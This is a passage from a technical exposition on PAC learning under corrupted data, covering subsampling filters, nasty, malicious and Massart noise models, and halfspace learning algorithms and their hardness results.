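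The remedy is to collect a million tosses and run the algorithm on a random 10,000 of them. The adversary can now change 10,000 tosses, but it does not know which ones the algorithm will use. Whatever it does, the number of heads in the subsample still varies by chance by about 50, so the probability of a "yes" returns to about 1%. This procedure is called the *subsampling filter*. It draws m examples and runs the original algorithm on a random n of them.

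Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that the filter works for every algorithm when the adversary can only add points. They also showed that SQ algorithms need no filter against any standard type of corruption, because they use only averages over the sample. If one of the n clean examples is replaced, the maximum amount by which an adversary can raise an average changes by only order 1/n. This maximum is therefore nearly the same for almost all samples, so an oblivious adversary can do about as much damage as one that sees the sample.

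They conjectured that the filter works for all algorithms and all reasonable types of corruption, which Blanc and Valiant later proved. The larger sample in their theorem has size m of order n⁴(ln K)²/γ⁴, where γ is the largest change in the algorithm's probability of success and K is the number of forms that any one example can take after the adversary acts. If the adversary can only flip yes/no labels or only delete examples, K = 2. Under nasty noise, K is the number of possible examples, so ln K is proportional to the number of bits needed to record one.

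A polynomial-time algorithm still runs in polynomial time with the filter, but the guarantee requires far too many examples to be practical. With n = 100, K = 2 and γ = 10%, the formula gives about 480 billion examples, ignoring its constant factor.

### Why a random subsample is enough

Blanc and Valiant show that some adaptive adversaries give the learner data that no single oblivious adversary can reproduce, which rules out a natural way to prove the theorem. Their example uses fair coin tosses with η = 1/2. The adaptive adversary changes every toss to whichever result is more common, so the sample is all heads or all tails, with equal probability, and any two tosses that the learner draws from it match. Under an oblivious adversary, the learner sees independent tosses of a single coin. These always match only if the coin always lands the same way up, and then heads and tails are not equally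 likely.

However, an oblivious adversary may choose a coin that always lands heads or always lands tails, since each is within total variation 1/2 of a fair coin. Picking one of these two coins at random reproduces the adaptive adversary's data exactly. The learner's probability of failure against the random pick is the average of its probabilities of failure against the two coins, so it is at least as likely to fail against one of them as against the adaptive adversary. A learner that withstands every oblivious adversary therefore withstands this adaptive one too.

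The general proof divides the samples that an adaptive adversary might produce into cases. Within each case, the n examples in the subsample must be nearly independent, and their distribution must be one that an oblivious adversary is permitted to choose. If every possible corrupted sample is its own case, the n examples are nearly independent as long as m is much larger than n². But the m examples may be a poor match for any permitted distribution when D is spread over far more than m values. If there is only one case, the distribution is permitted, but the n examples can be as dependent as the matching tosses.

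Blanc and Valiant take a middle course and define each case by the values of some randomly chosen corrupted examples. They strengthen the *pinning lemma*, a result from statistical physics, which shows that fixing these values makes most small groups of the remaining examples nearly independent. Fixing about n²(ln K)/γ² values is enough. To keep the distribution within the adversary's limits, the sample must be larger than this number by another factor of about n²(ln K)/γ², and the product is the m in their theorem.

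### When the extra data are necessary

For some tasks, any method needs more data against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one. Suppose a distribution is uniform over an unknown number of values, and the learner must estimate that number. The learner can do this by counting matching pairs in the sample, since 10,000 draws from a million values contain about 50 pairs, while 10,000 draws from two million contain about 25. An oblivious adversary that deletes 1% of the values barely changes the count. An adaptive adversary can delete one member of every pair, and the learner can then tell only that the number of values is large. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for N values, about √N examples are enough against oblivious deletion, but about N are needed against adaptive deletion.

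The increase is smaller in the standard problem of deciding whether a normal distribution has mean zero or a mean some distance away. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) shows that in some cases, n examples are enough against an oblivious adversary that adds points, but an adaptive one raises the number to about n^(4/3), for example from 1,000 to 10,000. In other problems, there is hardly any increase. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that deciding which of two known distributions produced the data requires similar sample sizes against both kinds of adversary, after a slight adjustment to the corruption rate.

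The required sample must also grow with the number of possible examples. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a class of distributions over infinitely many values. A learner can estimate any member of the class when an oblivious adversary adds points, but no amount of data is enough when an adaptive adversary does. The adaptive adversary takes a sample from one distribution and adds the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from a sample of another, which makes the two distributions hard to tell apart. They call the problem somewhat contrived. The result is consistent with the general theorem, whose sample size becomes infinite when K does.

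Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset secret from an attacker adds little protection. This holds only if the learner can collect far more data than the original algorithm uses.

### Choosing which examples to corrupt

The subsampling filter does not stop a nasty adversary from removing a chosen kind of clean example, such as all records of a rare disorder. ERM can tolerate such removals given unlimited time, although the lowest error that a fixed classifier can guarantee rises from η/(1 − η) to 2η. Blanc, Huang and colleagues asked whether polynomial-time learners can tolerate them too. There was some reason to doubt this, because two general methods for building learners that tolerate malicious noise had no known counterpart for nasty noise.

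They proved that, in distribution-independent learning, if a polynomial-time learner has total error at most ε under malicious noise at rate η, then another polynomial-time learner has error at most about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate.

Because of the subsampling filter, the proof only has to handle total variation contamination, in which the adversary removes a fraction η of D and adds the same amount of false data. The rest of D still has correct labels. If the adversary removes the patients with the rare disorder, the learner receives correct records from a population without the disorder, mixed with false records. A distribution-independent learner works for that population too. It also withstands the false records, because they amount to Huber contamination, which a malicious adversary can imitate. Its rule therefore has error at most ε on the remaining part of D, which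 has probability 1 − η. In the worst case, the rule is wrong on everything the adversary removed, which adds η to its error.

If the original learner reaches the error limit for malicious noise, the new learner reaches the error limit for nasty noise. At η = 10%, these limits are 11.1% and 20%.

The theorem also extends the two general methods to nasty noise. One is Servedio's version of boosting, which combines many rules that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. The other, by Kearns and Li, starts from any polynomial-time learner that needs n clean examples. Such a learner already tolerates corruption rates well below 1/n, because its sample then probably contains no false examples. Their method raises the tolerable rate to order (log n)/n, as long as this is below order ε. If constants are ignored, the gain is about sevenfold for n = 1,000.

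### A gap when the distribution is fixed

This proof does not work for a learner designed for one distribution, since the learner may fail on the population that remains after the removal. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that nasty noise can be much harder for such learners to handle than malicious noise if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. For any ratio r, there is then a concept class and a rate η for which a polynomial-time learner can learn accurately from uniformly distributed points under malicious noise at rate η. Under nasty noise at rate η/r, no polynomial-time learner reaches even 51% accuracy on the same class and distribution.

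Their construction hides a secret key in the data. On one part of the domain, the "value side", the labels come from a function that looks random to any fast algorithm without the key. The other part, the "key side", is divided into many blocks whose points all share a label, and together these labels form a codeword that leads to the key.

Under malicious noise, true examples survive in every block. The adversary can add false ones, but the block then contains both labels in large numbers. Since the learner knows how many true examples to expect, it can recognise the tampering and mark that bit as unknown. The code lets the learner narrow the codeword to a short list even when many bits are unknown, and the learner then uses the value-side examples to pick the right one.

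A nasty adversary can change every label in a block, so the learner finds no contradiction. All the codewords are mostly "no" bits, so the adversary only has to change the few "yes" blocks to "no". The key side then looks the same for every key, and the learner is left with only labels that look random.

If a fraction q of the bits are "yes", the nasty adversary needs to corrupt about a fraction q of the key side, while the code tolerates missing bits up to a fraction of order q log(1/q). The ratio of the second fraction to the first grows without limit as q shrinks, but the corruption rates become very small. In the construction for r = 2, nasty noise at a rate of 1 in 65,536 defeats every fast learner, while some fast learner withstands malicious noise at a rate of about 1 in 7,500.

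This is consistent with the result for distribution-independent learners, because no fast learner can learn this class on every distribution, even from clean data. For example, if all the points are on the value side, the sample contains no usable information about the key. The class is artificial, and it is an open question whether natural classes have a similar gap.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

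The learner in this construction succeeds under malicious noise because it uses contradictions as evidence of tampering. A simpler learner discards them by removing pairs of examples that have the same point but opposite labels until none remain. Blanc, Huang and colleagues call this an ICE algorithm, for "ignore contradictory examples", and point out that many SQ algorithms have a natural ICE version. If an algorithm codes labels as +1 and −1 and uses the data only through averages of the label times a function of the point, a contradictory pair contributes zero to every average.

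For ICE learners, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two. If an efficient ICE learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then for any constant c < 1/2, some efficient learner for the same distribution tolerates nasty noise at rate cη with almost the same error.

The reason is that a malicious adversary can delete a true example from an ICE learner's data by adding a copy with the opposite label. Suppose a nasty adversary with a rate of 5% replaces 45 of 900 clean examples. A malicious adversary that controls 100 of 1,000 examples can use 45 to contradict the same 45 clean examples, 45 to add the nasty adversary's false examples, and 10 to form five contradictory pairs. After the learner discards all the contradictions, it has exactly the sample that the nasty adversary would have produced.

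If one-way functions exist, the factor of two cannot be improved. The proof uses another class with a key side and a value side. Suppose malicious noise is 10%, nasty noise is 8% and the key side makes up 13% of the domain. Of 1,000 examples, about 130 fall on the key side. The nasty adversary replaces 65 of them with contradictory copies of the other 65, which leaves no information about the key and is within its budget of about 80.

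The malicious adversary can add only about 100 false examples, against about 117 true ones that survive on the key side. An ICE learner can still recover the key, using a code that tolerates wrong bits. It guesses each bit at random, with a higher chance of choosing a label the larger its lead in the block. A majority vote in each block would not work, because the adversary could win most of the blocks by one vote each.

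### Raising confidence under nasty noise

With clean data, a learner can make failure very unlikely by training a rule on each of several separate batches, testing the rules on held-out examples and keeping the best one. If each batch produces a good rule half the time, ten batches are enough to reduce the chance of getting no good rule to about 1 in 1,000. This method can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary sees all the data before the learner splits them and can base its corruption of the training batches on the held-out examples.

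Blanc, Huang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the class has only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". The learner finds the majority label in its batch and usually returns the matching rule. With small probability, say 5%, it instead searches the batch for a special point that encodes a list of ordinary points. It then gives the majority label to the points on the list and the opposite label to all other ordinary points. Special points never occur in clean data, and there are 100 times as many ordinary points as examples in the sample.

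The adversary replaces some examples with a special point that lists every ordinary point in the clean sample, including the held-out ones. A faulty rule now labels every held-out example correctly but gets at least 99% of new points wrong. The learner cannot use testing to tell the faulty rules from the correct ones, so it ends up with a faulty rule about 5% of the time, however many batches it uses.

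The replacement that Blanc, Huang and colleagues propose does no testing:

1. Shuffle the data and split them into k groups.
2. Train one rule on each group.
3. To label a new point, pick one of the k rules at random and use its label.

The result is a randomised classifier whose error is the average error of the k rules. If the original learner has expected error ε under nasty noise, then with k = 4.5 ln(2/δ)/α² groups, this average exceeds ε + α with probability at most δ. For α = 5%, about 9,500 groups limit the chance of failure to 1%, and about 26,000 limit it to one in a million.

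After the shuffle, the clean contents of the groups are independent of one another, and so are the numbers of corrupted examples in them. The adversary can still make the number of corruptions in a group depend on its clean data, for instance by corrupting more examples in groups whose clean data happen to be vulnerable. Suppose it could push the average error above ε + α with probability δ. In those cases, the distribution of a randomly chosen group would still be close to its usual one, within √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)) in total variation. An adversary facing a single group could therefore imitate the attack and force an expected error above ε, which contradicts the assumption about the original learner.

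Because the procedure averages bad rules with good ones, it does not work for a learner that fails half the time. But when high confidence is required, it greatly reduces the amount of data the subsampling filter needs. The filter's sample size on its own grows as 1/γ⁴, so reducing γ from 1% to one in a million would multiply it by 10¹⁶, whereas the number of groups in the procedure would less than triple. It is an open question whether a fixed classifier can achieve the same reduction.

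## Noisy labels compared with contaminated examples

In many datasets the points are genuine and only some labels are wrong, as when a radiologist misreads a scan. Wrong labels alone can do as much harm as replaced examples, since the nasty adversary that forced an error of 2η changed only labels. But if the wrong labels occur at random, a learner with enough data can approximate the true rule to any desired accuracy, even when 30% of the labels are wrong.

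### Five models of label noise

In all of these models the points come from D and only the labels change. The models differ in how the flips may vary from point to point.

- *Random classification noise*, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, flips every label independently with the same probability η < 1/2.
- *Class-conditional noise* flips true "yes" labels with probability η₊ and true "no" labels with probability η₋, where η₊ + η₋ < 1.
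- *Massart noise* gives each point x its own flip probability η(x), which the learner does not know. No η(x) may exceed a cap η < 1/2.
- *Tsybakov noise* has no such cap, and η(x) may approach 1/2, but only at a small share of the points.
- *Adversarial label noise*, or agnostic noise, lets an adversary change any fraction η of the labels it likes.

Under class-conditional noise, one of the two noise rates may exceed 1/2. Suppose 60% of people with a disorder are undiagnosed and 10% of healthy people are falsely diagnosed. Most of the sick then have the wrong label, but a diagnosis is still more common among the sick (40%) than among the healthy (10%). The condition η₊ + η₋ < 1 guarantees that diagnoses are more common among the sick.

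Diochnos gives a common form of the Tsybakov condition. The probability of drawing a point whose flip probability η(x) is at least 1/2 − t must be at most A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t up to 1/2, where A > 0 and α between 0 and 1 are fixed. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of points can have a flip probability of 40% or more, and at most 1% can have one of 49% or more.

Massart noise can equivalently be described by an adversary who gains control of each label with probability η and decides whether to flip it without looking at the rest of the sample. *Malicious classification noise*, which Robert Sloan studied, is the same except that the adversary may also take earlier examples into account.

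Diochnos sorts these models into three categories adapted from the statistics of missing data. Random classification noise is "noisy completely at random". Class-conditional, Massart and Tsybakov noise are "noisy at random", because the label flips depend on the data but are still random. "Noisy not at random" covers adversarial noise, including malicious noise and its label-only version. Nasty noise is also adversarial, although Diochnos classes it and its label-only version as poisoning. Other authors define the categories differently, and some put all noise that depends on the data point in the last category.

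### Why random flips are mild

Suppose a rule has true error e and labels flip at random with probability η. The rule disagrees with an observed label if the rule is wrong and the label did not flip, which has probability (1 − η)e, or if the rule is right and the label flipped, which has probability η(1 − e). The observed error is the sum, η + (1 − 2η)e.

At η = 30%, a rule with a true error of 2% has an observed error of 30.8%, and a rule with a true error of 10% has an observed error of 34%. The noise raises both figures but keeps them in the same order, so ERM still works. The formula applies to every rule, so the noise preserves the ranking of the whole class, even if the true rule is outside it.

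Learning from noisy labels takes a larger sample. The noise has multiplied the gap between the two rules by 1 − 2η, shrinking it from 8 percentage points to 3.2. The number of examples needed to detect a gap is proportional to one over its square, so the sample must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 6.25 at η = 30% and 100 at η = 45%. For a finite class C that contains the true rule, Diochnos proves that 2 ln(2|C|/δ)/(ε²(1 − 2η)²) examples are enough. With 1,000 rules, a target error of 10% and 99% confidence, that is about 15,300 examples at η = 30% and 244,000 at η = 45%.

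When the flip probability varies, a mistake at point x adds to the observed error with weight 1 − 2η(x), so mistakes in noisy places count for less. For example, one rule might be wrong on 4% of the points, all noise-free, and another on 8%, all with a flip probability of 30%. The first rule's mistakes add 4 points to its observed error and the second's add only 3.2, so the worse rule looks better. Under Massart noise, the true rule still has the lowest observed error, because every mistake has a weight of at least 1 − 2η, which is positive. With class-conditional noise, the weight can be negative. At η₊ = 60% it is −0.2 for sick patients, so missing them lowers the observed error that ERM minimizes. A learner that knows the two rates can instead answer "yes" wherever the share of "yes" labels is closer to 40% than to 10%.

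Diochnos also presents Sloan's proof that ERM needs no more examples under malicious classification noise than under random flips. In malicious classification noise, the adversary controls a random set of labels and decides whether to flip each one. Suppose all of these labels are flipped, as under random flips, and the adversary then undoes some of the flips. Each correction removes one mistake from the true rule's count and at most one from any other rule's, so any rule that made more mistakes than the true rule still does.

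### Learning from averages

ERM can take exponential time, but Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* showed how to make fast statistical query (SQ) learners tolerate random label flips. These learners use only averages over the data, and the method converts any of them into one that works at any flip rate below 1/2.

A learner for conjunctions, for example, can estimate the share of examples that lack a certain attribute and have the label "yes". If the attribute belongs to the true rule, that share is zero on clean data. Suppose half of all examples lack the attribute and η = 30%. If the clean share is zero, the noise gives 30% of that half a false "yes" label, so the observed share is 15%. If the clean share is 10%, the observed share is 19%. For any clean share, the observed share is 0.3 × 0.5 plus 0.4 times the clean share, so the learner can solve for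 the clean share.

The same correction works for any query. The learner splits the function it wants to average into a part that ignores the label and a part that changes sign when the label flips. Random flips don't change the first part's average but multiply the second's by 1 − 2η, so the learner divides the second by 1 − 2η. This division also magnifies sampling error, so the learner again needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. If η is unknown, the learner can try a range of values and keep the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh noisy examples, because random flips don't change how the rules rank by error rate.

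Some learning problems are tractable under random label flips even though they have no efficient statistical query (SQ) learner. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy parities that depend only on roughly the first log d · log log d of the d bits.

Kearns's conversion fails under Massart noise because the factor 1 − 2η(x) varies in a way the learner does not know. In the conjunction example, an observed share of 15% could mean that the attribute is in the rule and the label of every example without it flips with probability 30%. It could also mean that the attribute is not in the rule, the clean share is 15% and none of those labels flip.

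### Flips packed into one region

Suppose 20% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 are flipped, and 200 of the examples fall in a region where the true label is "yes". Random flips reverse about 40 of the labels in that region, and the other 160 still give the right answer by a wide margin. An adversary can use all 200 flips in the region and reverse every label there. The other 800 labels are then correct, but the region looks exactly like clean data from the opposite rule.

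The same 200 flips can instead split a region of 400 examples evenly between "yes" and "no". This tie is the source of the 2η limit for fixed classifiers. Massart noise cannot do this. With a cap of 20%, it flips on average at most 40 of the 200 labels in the smaller region, so a majority vote there still gives the correct label.

The type of noise matters for learners that depend on a few rare points. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) studies learners that search a large pool of unlabelled data for the points whose labels would be most useful. The method extends to Massart noise, because majority votes correct the flipped labels. Adversarial noise can fall entirely on the rare points the search uses, and extending the main result to that case is an open problem.

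### Two ways to measure the error

Work on contamination usually measures a learner's error against the true rule, while work on adversarial label noise usually measures it against the corrupted labels and compares it with OPT, the lowest such error that any rule in the class achieves.

A rule's error against the true labels can be very different from its error against the corrupted labels. In the case of the 400-example region, the true rule has an error of zero against the true labels and 20% against the corrupted ones. A rule that is wrong throughout the region and right elsewhere has an error of 40% against the true labels, but also 20% against the corrupted ones. A learner therefore cannot use the corrupted labels to tell the two rules apart, and if it returns the bad one, it has still matched OPT exactly.

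A learner's error against the corrupted labels and its error against the true rule differ by at most η, the fraction of corrupted labels. A learner with error η + ε against the corrupted labels therefore has error at most 2η + ε against the true rule, so the two figures may describe the same algorithm. A randomised classifier can reduce the error against the true rule to about η, as explained in a later section. When labels are flipped at random, the conversion is exact, so an observed error of 34% at η = 30% means a true error of 10%.

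### Halfspaces under Massart noise

ERM comes within ε of OPT under Massart noise, as under any label noise, given on the order of V/ε² examples, so the difficulty is running time. In 1988 Sloan asked for a fast learner for disjunctions under Massart noise. Disjunctions are rules such as "yes if attribute 2 or attribute 5 is present", and they are a special case of halfspaces. For three decades nobody found such a learner, even one that only had to reach 49% error when the noise rate was capped at 1%.

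Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that works for every distribution of points. Its error against the observed labels is at most η + ε. Somewhat simplified, it works as follows:

1. Fit a halfspace by minimising a loss. Each point on the wrong side of the boundary, according to its observed label, adds 1 − η times its distance from the boundary. Each point on the right side subtracts η times its distance.
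2. Find a distance T such that, among the points farther than T from the boundary, the halfspace disagrees with at most about a fraction η of the labels.
3. Label those points with this halfspace and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining points until few are left.

The loss is convex, so a computer can minimise it quickly. For points at a given distance from a halfspace's boundary, the average loss is that distance times the amount by which the disagreement rate exceeds η. The true halfspace disagrees with the label at each point with probability at most η, so its average loss is at most zero, and the fitted halfspace's average loss is no higher. There must then be a distance T beyond which the fitted halfspace's disagreement rate is at most η, because the total loss would be positive if the rate were above η beyond every distance. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces, each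 used on its own part of the space, so the learner is improper.

They state the corresponding error against the true rule as 2η + ε, but a direct calculation gives a smaller bound. Wherever a rule is wrong, it disagrees with the observed label with probability at least 1 − η, so its true error is at most (η + ε)/(1 − η). At η = 10%, ignoring ε, this is about 11% rather than 20%.

Repeating the fit on separate regions is necessary. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos prove that minimising any single convex loss over the whole space can produce a halfspace no better than guessing.

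#### Fewer examples when there is a margin

Two independent results reduce the number of examples needed when the classes are well separated. Suppose the points are scaled to have length at most 1 and none lies within a distance γ, the *margin*, of the true boundary. The best earlier polynomial-time method needed order 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) and *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) reduced this to order 1/(γ²ε²). If γ and ε are both 0.1 and constants are ignored, the number drops from ten million to ten thousand.

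Earlier methods estimated the loss inside regions that might contain only a fraction ε of the data, and so wasted most of the sample. The new methods use every example but give more weight to those near the current boundary. In the version by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, each example moves the boundary by an amount inversely proportional to γ plus its distance from the boundary. An example that contradicts the current rule also counts (1 − η)/η times as much as one that agrees with it, or nine times at η = 10%. This weighting makes the loss behave more like a plain count of mistakes.

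The new sample size matches the best known for fast learners under random flips. With unlimited time, order 1/(γ²ε) examples would be enough, but Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite evidence from SQ algorithms that fast learners need the factor 1/ε². The error guarantee η + ε is weaker under Massart noise, because OPT can be far below η, whereas under random flips η is the best possible error.

#### Why η may be the limit for fast learners

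Suppose the cap is 30% but only 1% of the points have noisy labels. Then the true halfspace disagrees with at most 0.3% of all labels, yet the algorithms above guarantee only that the error is at most about 30%.

There is strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better in general. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proved that an efficient SQ algorithm cannot reach an error below some constant multiple of η, even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log d)^c) for a constant c < 1, which tends to zero as the number of coordinates d grows. In their construction, the "yes" points and the "no" points have nearly the same low-order averages, so queries reveal almost nothing about the labels. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised the lower bound to η itself,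 which the known algorithms match.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the barrier at a constant multiple of η from SQ algorithms to all polynomial-time algorithms, including improper ones. Their proof relies on the hardness of *Learning with Errors*, a problem from cryptography in which each sample consists of a random vector and its inner product with a secret vector, computed modulo a fixed number and with a small error added. They assume that no algorithm can distinguish such samples from purely random ones in time 2^(k^c) for any c < 1, where k is the length of the secret.

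The proof converts these samples into labelled points. If there is a secret, the labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise, and if there is none, they are almost independent of the points. A learner with error well below η would succeed only in the first case, which would solve the cryptographic problem. The barrier disappears when OPT is far below ε/d, because a sample of order d/ε examples then probably contains no false labels.

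Other kinds of noise give very different results for halfspaces on arbitrary distributions. Under random flips, polynomial-time learners can get as close to OPT as desired. Under Tsybakov noise, Nasser and Tiegel show that efficient SQ algorithms cannot achieve even an error below 1/2 for constant A and α bounded away from 1. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a similar result by Amit Daniely for adversarial label noise, under which it is hard to do noticeably better than guessing even if OPT is close to zero.

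#### Testing the assumptions

These barriers do not apply when the points have a known, well-behaved distribution. If the points are normally distributed and the boundary passes through their centre, polynomial-time learners come within ε of OPT under Massart noise. But such a learner may fail without warning on data that break its assumptions.

A *testable learner* guards against this by either rejecting the data or returning a rule. It must be unlikely to return a rule with error above OPT + ε on any data, and unlikely to reject data that satisfy the assumptions. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives a polynomial-time testable learner for boundaries through the centre, when η is below 1/2 by a fixed amount.

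*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on the boundary. Its algorithm first finds a candidate halfspace and then cuts the space into thin slabs parallel to the candidate's boundary. It checks that each slab holds the right share of the points and that their averages, including those of squares and higher powers, roughly match a normal distribution's. Finally, it checks that no low-degree polynomial picks out a part of the slab where the labels systematically contradict the candidate.

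The complexity is more than polynomial, growing as d raised to a power of about 1/(1 − 2η)², times a power of log(1/ε). If the rarer label has probability p larger than ε, then p replaces ε in the logarithm. Lower bounds for SQ algorithms suggest that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Here 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 100 at η = 45%, is in the exponent, whereas for random flips it only multiplied the sample size.

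Learning can be faster when the noise is more regular. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) describes a polynomial-time learner for cases where one label is rare and the flip probability falls regularly enough with distance from the boundary. The flip probability may reach 1/2 at the boundary, which Massart noise does not allow.

### What carries over to contaminated examples

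A guarantee against contamination also covers the matching kind of label noise. A malicious adversary can imitate Massart noise by keeping each point it controls and flipping its label with probability η(x)/η. A nasty adversary can imitate adversarial label noise by changing only labels. However, the guarantee may be weak for label noise. At η = 10%, the best guarantee for a fixed classifier under malicious noise is an error of 11.1%, whereas under random flips at the same rate ERM can make the error as small as desired.

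Guarantees for randomly flipped labels do not carry over to contaminated examples, although statistical query (SQ) learners retain some protection. Reyzin gives a theorem that any class with an efficient SQ learner also has an efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of ε, up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the limit of ε/(1 + ε).

Guarantees for adversarial label noise carry over to Huber contamination if the learner works for every distribution of points. Under Huber contamination, the learner's data come from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηE, and the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels in it. We can therefore treat the mixture as a distribution of points with adversarial label noise. A learner that comes within ε of OPT on the mixture returns a rule with error at most η + ε there. Clean examples make up 1 − η of the mixture, so the rule's error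 on D is at most (η + ε)/(1 − η), which is the limit for fixed classifiers plus a small excess.

The reverse also holds, because any distribution in which a fraction η of the labels are false is a Huber mixture of its correctly and falsely labelled parts. Hardness results for noisy labels therefore apply to Huber contamination. If Learning with Errors is as hard as assumed, no polynomial-time learner for halfspaces on arbitrary distributions can keep its error within a constant multiple of η under Huber contamination. Such a learner would reach an error far below the cap on Massart data with a tiny OPT, which the same assumption rules out.

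This equivalence fails for learners that rely on a known distribution. Under label noise, normally distributed points stay normally distributed, but an adversary that adds or replaces points can destroy the pattern the learner relies on. Fast learners then need a way to find or neutralise the planted points, which the next section describes.

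## Classifiers that tolerate contamination in polynomial time

ERM reaches the error limits for contaminated data but can take exponential time. Kearns and Li's general method makes any polynomial-time learner tolerate some malicious noise, but the noise rate it allows shrinks as the concept class grows. The polynomial-time learners that tolerate much more noise rely on assumptions about the distribution of the clean points, which let them remove planted points or limit their influence.

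### Waiting for a clean sample

Suppose a fast learner needs m clean examples. Kearns and Li run it on many separate samples of size m, hoping that at least one contains no false examples. They then keep the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a further test sample. The test sample also contains false examples, but if η is below about ε/8, there are too few to make a bad rule look better than a good one.

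At a corruption rate η of (ln m)/m, which is 0.69% for m = 1,000, a sample has about seven false examples on average, and about one sample in a thousand has none. If the learner succeeds on half of these clean samples, about 9,400 runs give a 99% chance of at least one good rule. Doubling the corruption rate would make clean samples a thousand times rarer. The number of runs grows exponentially with ηm, so the method takes polynomial time only if η is at most of order (log m)/m.

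This rate is low because any learner needs at least order V/ε examples, so the method can tolerate a rate of at most order (ε/V) ln(V/ε). For half-spaces with 100 coordinates and a target error of 10%, that is about 0.7%, ignoring constants, compared with a limit of 9.1% for learners with unlimited time, and the gap widens as the number of coordinates grows.

Some classes have fast learners that do much better. For rules that depend only on how many 1s a string contains, Kearns and Li take the majority label for each count, which tolerates rates up to ε/8. For conjunctions, they show that a fast learner that comes close to the limit and outputs a conjunction would give a better approximation algorithm for set cover, the problem of covering a set with as few of the given subsets as possible. For half-spaces on arbitrary distributions, no fast learner can keep its error within a constant multiple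 of η if Learning with Errors is hard, as explained above.

### Localisation for half-spaces

Fast learners can tolerate higher contamination rates if the clean points have a convenient distribution. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* gave a learner that tolerates rates of order ε²/log(d/ε) when the points are uniform on a ball in d dimensions. The rate was ε³/log²(d/ε) for *isotropic log-concave* distributions, which have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. The standard normal distribution is an example. Both rates depend on d only through a logarithm, but they are still far below ε.

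Pranjal Awasthi, Maria Florina Balcan and Philip Long raised the rate to order ε with a method called *localisation*, which Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, describes. It starts from a rough half-space and improves it in about log(1/ε) rounds:

1. Keep only the points within a distance b of the current boundary.
2. Give each of these points a weight between 0 and 1, discarding only a limited share of the total weight. For every boundary close to the current one, the weighted average of the squared distances to it must be about as small as it would be for clean points.
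3. Among the half-spaces close to the current one, choose the one with the lowest weighted *hinge loss*. This loss penalises points that are on the wrong side of the boundary, or only just on the right side.
4. Halve b and repeat.

Once the half-space is roughly right, most of its remaining mistakes are in a narrow band around its boundary, so each round only has to improve the labels there. Clean points in this band are close to every plausible boundary, and step 2 reduces the weight of planted points that are far from at least one.

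The adversary can respond by putting all its false examples inside the band. With η = 1% and a band that holds 10% of the clean distribution, these examples make up about 9% of the data in the band. In a band that holds only 1%, they make up about half, and the learner can no longer tell which label is right. The last band has width of order ε, so the method tolerates corruption rates up to a small constant times ε.

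Shen reduced the sample size from order d³ to order d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm also tolerates nasty noise at a rate of order ε if the learner can request a new batch of data in each round. These guarantees cover only half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, and they leave the constant in front of ε unspecified.

### Polynomial regression and one distant point

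*Polynomial regression*, introduced by Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio, handles many more classes when only the labels are corrupt. It codes the labels y as +1 and −1, finds the polynomial p of degree at most ℓ that minimizes the average of |y − p(x)|, and answers "yes" wherever p(x) is above a threshold. Such a polynomial has about d^ℓ coefficients, so the method is fast when ℓ is small.

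The method works if some polynomial p* of degree ℓ is within ε of the true rule on average. Each flipped label changes by 2, so flipping a fraction η of the labels raises the average error of p* to at most 2η + ε. The fitted polynomial's average error is no larger. With the best threshold, the share of mistakes is at most half the average error, so the classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε/2 of the observed labels.

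A single planted point can ruin this regression. Suppose 1,000 clean points are spaced evenly between −1 and 1, the true cut-off is 0, and the learner fits a straight line (a polynomial of degree 1). The best line is about 1.4x, which has a total error of about 414 and labels every point correctly. The adversary adds one point at x = 1,000 with the label −1 ("no"). The line 1.4x has a value of about 1,400 there, so its total error rises to about 1,800. The constant line −1 fits the planted point exactly and has a total error of 1,000. Regression therefore returns the constant line, which gets half the clean points wrong.

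Discarding points unusually far from the centre does not solve the problem in high dimensions. If the points are normally distributed with 100 coordinates and variance 1 in each, a typical point is about 10 from the centre, but only about 1 from it in any given direction. A planted point 10 out in a single direction is therefore at an ordinary distance from the centre, yet a polynomial that depends on that direction can be very large there.

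### Iterative polynomial filtering

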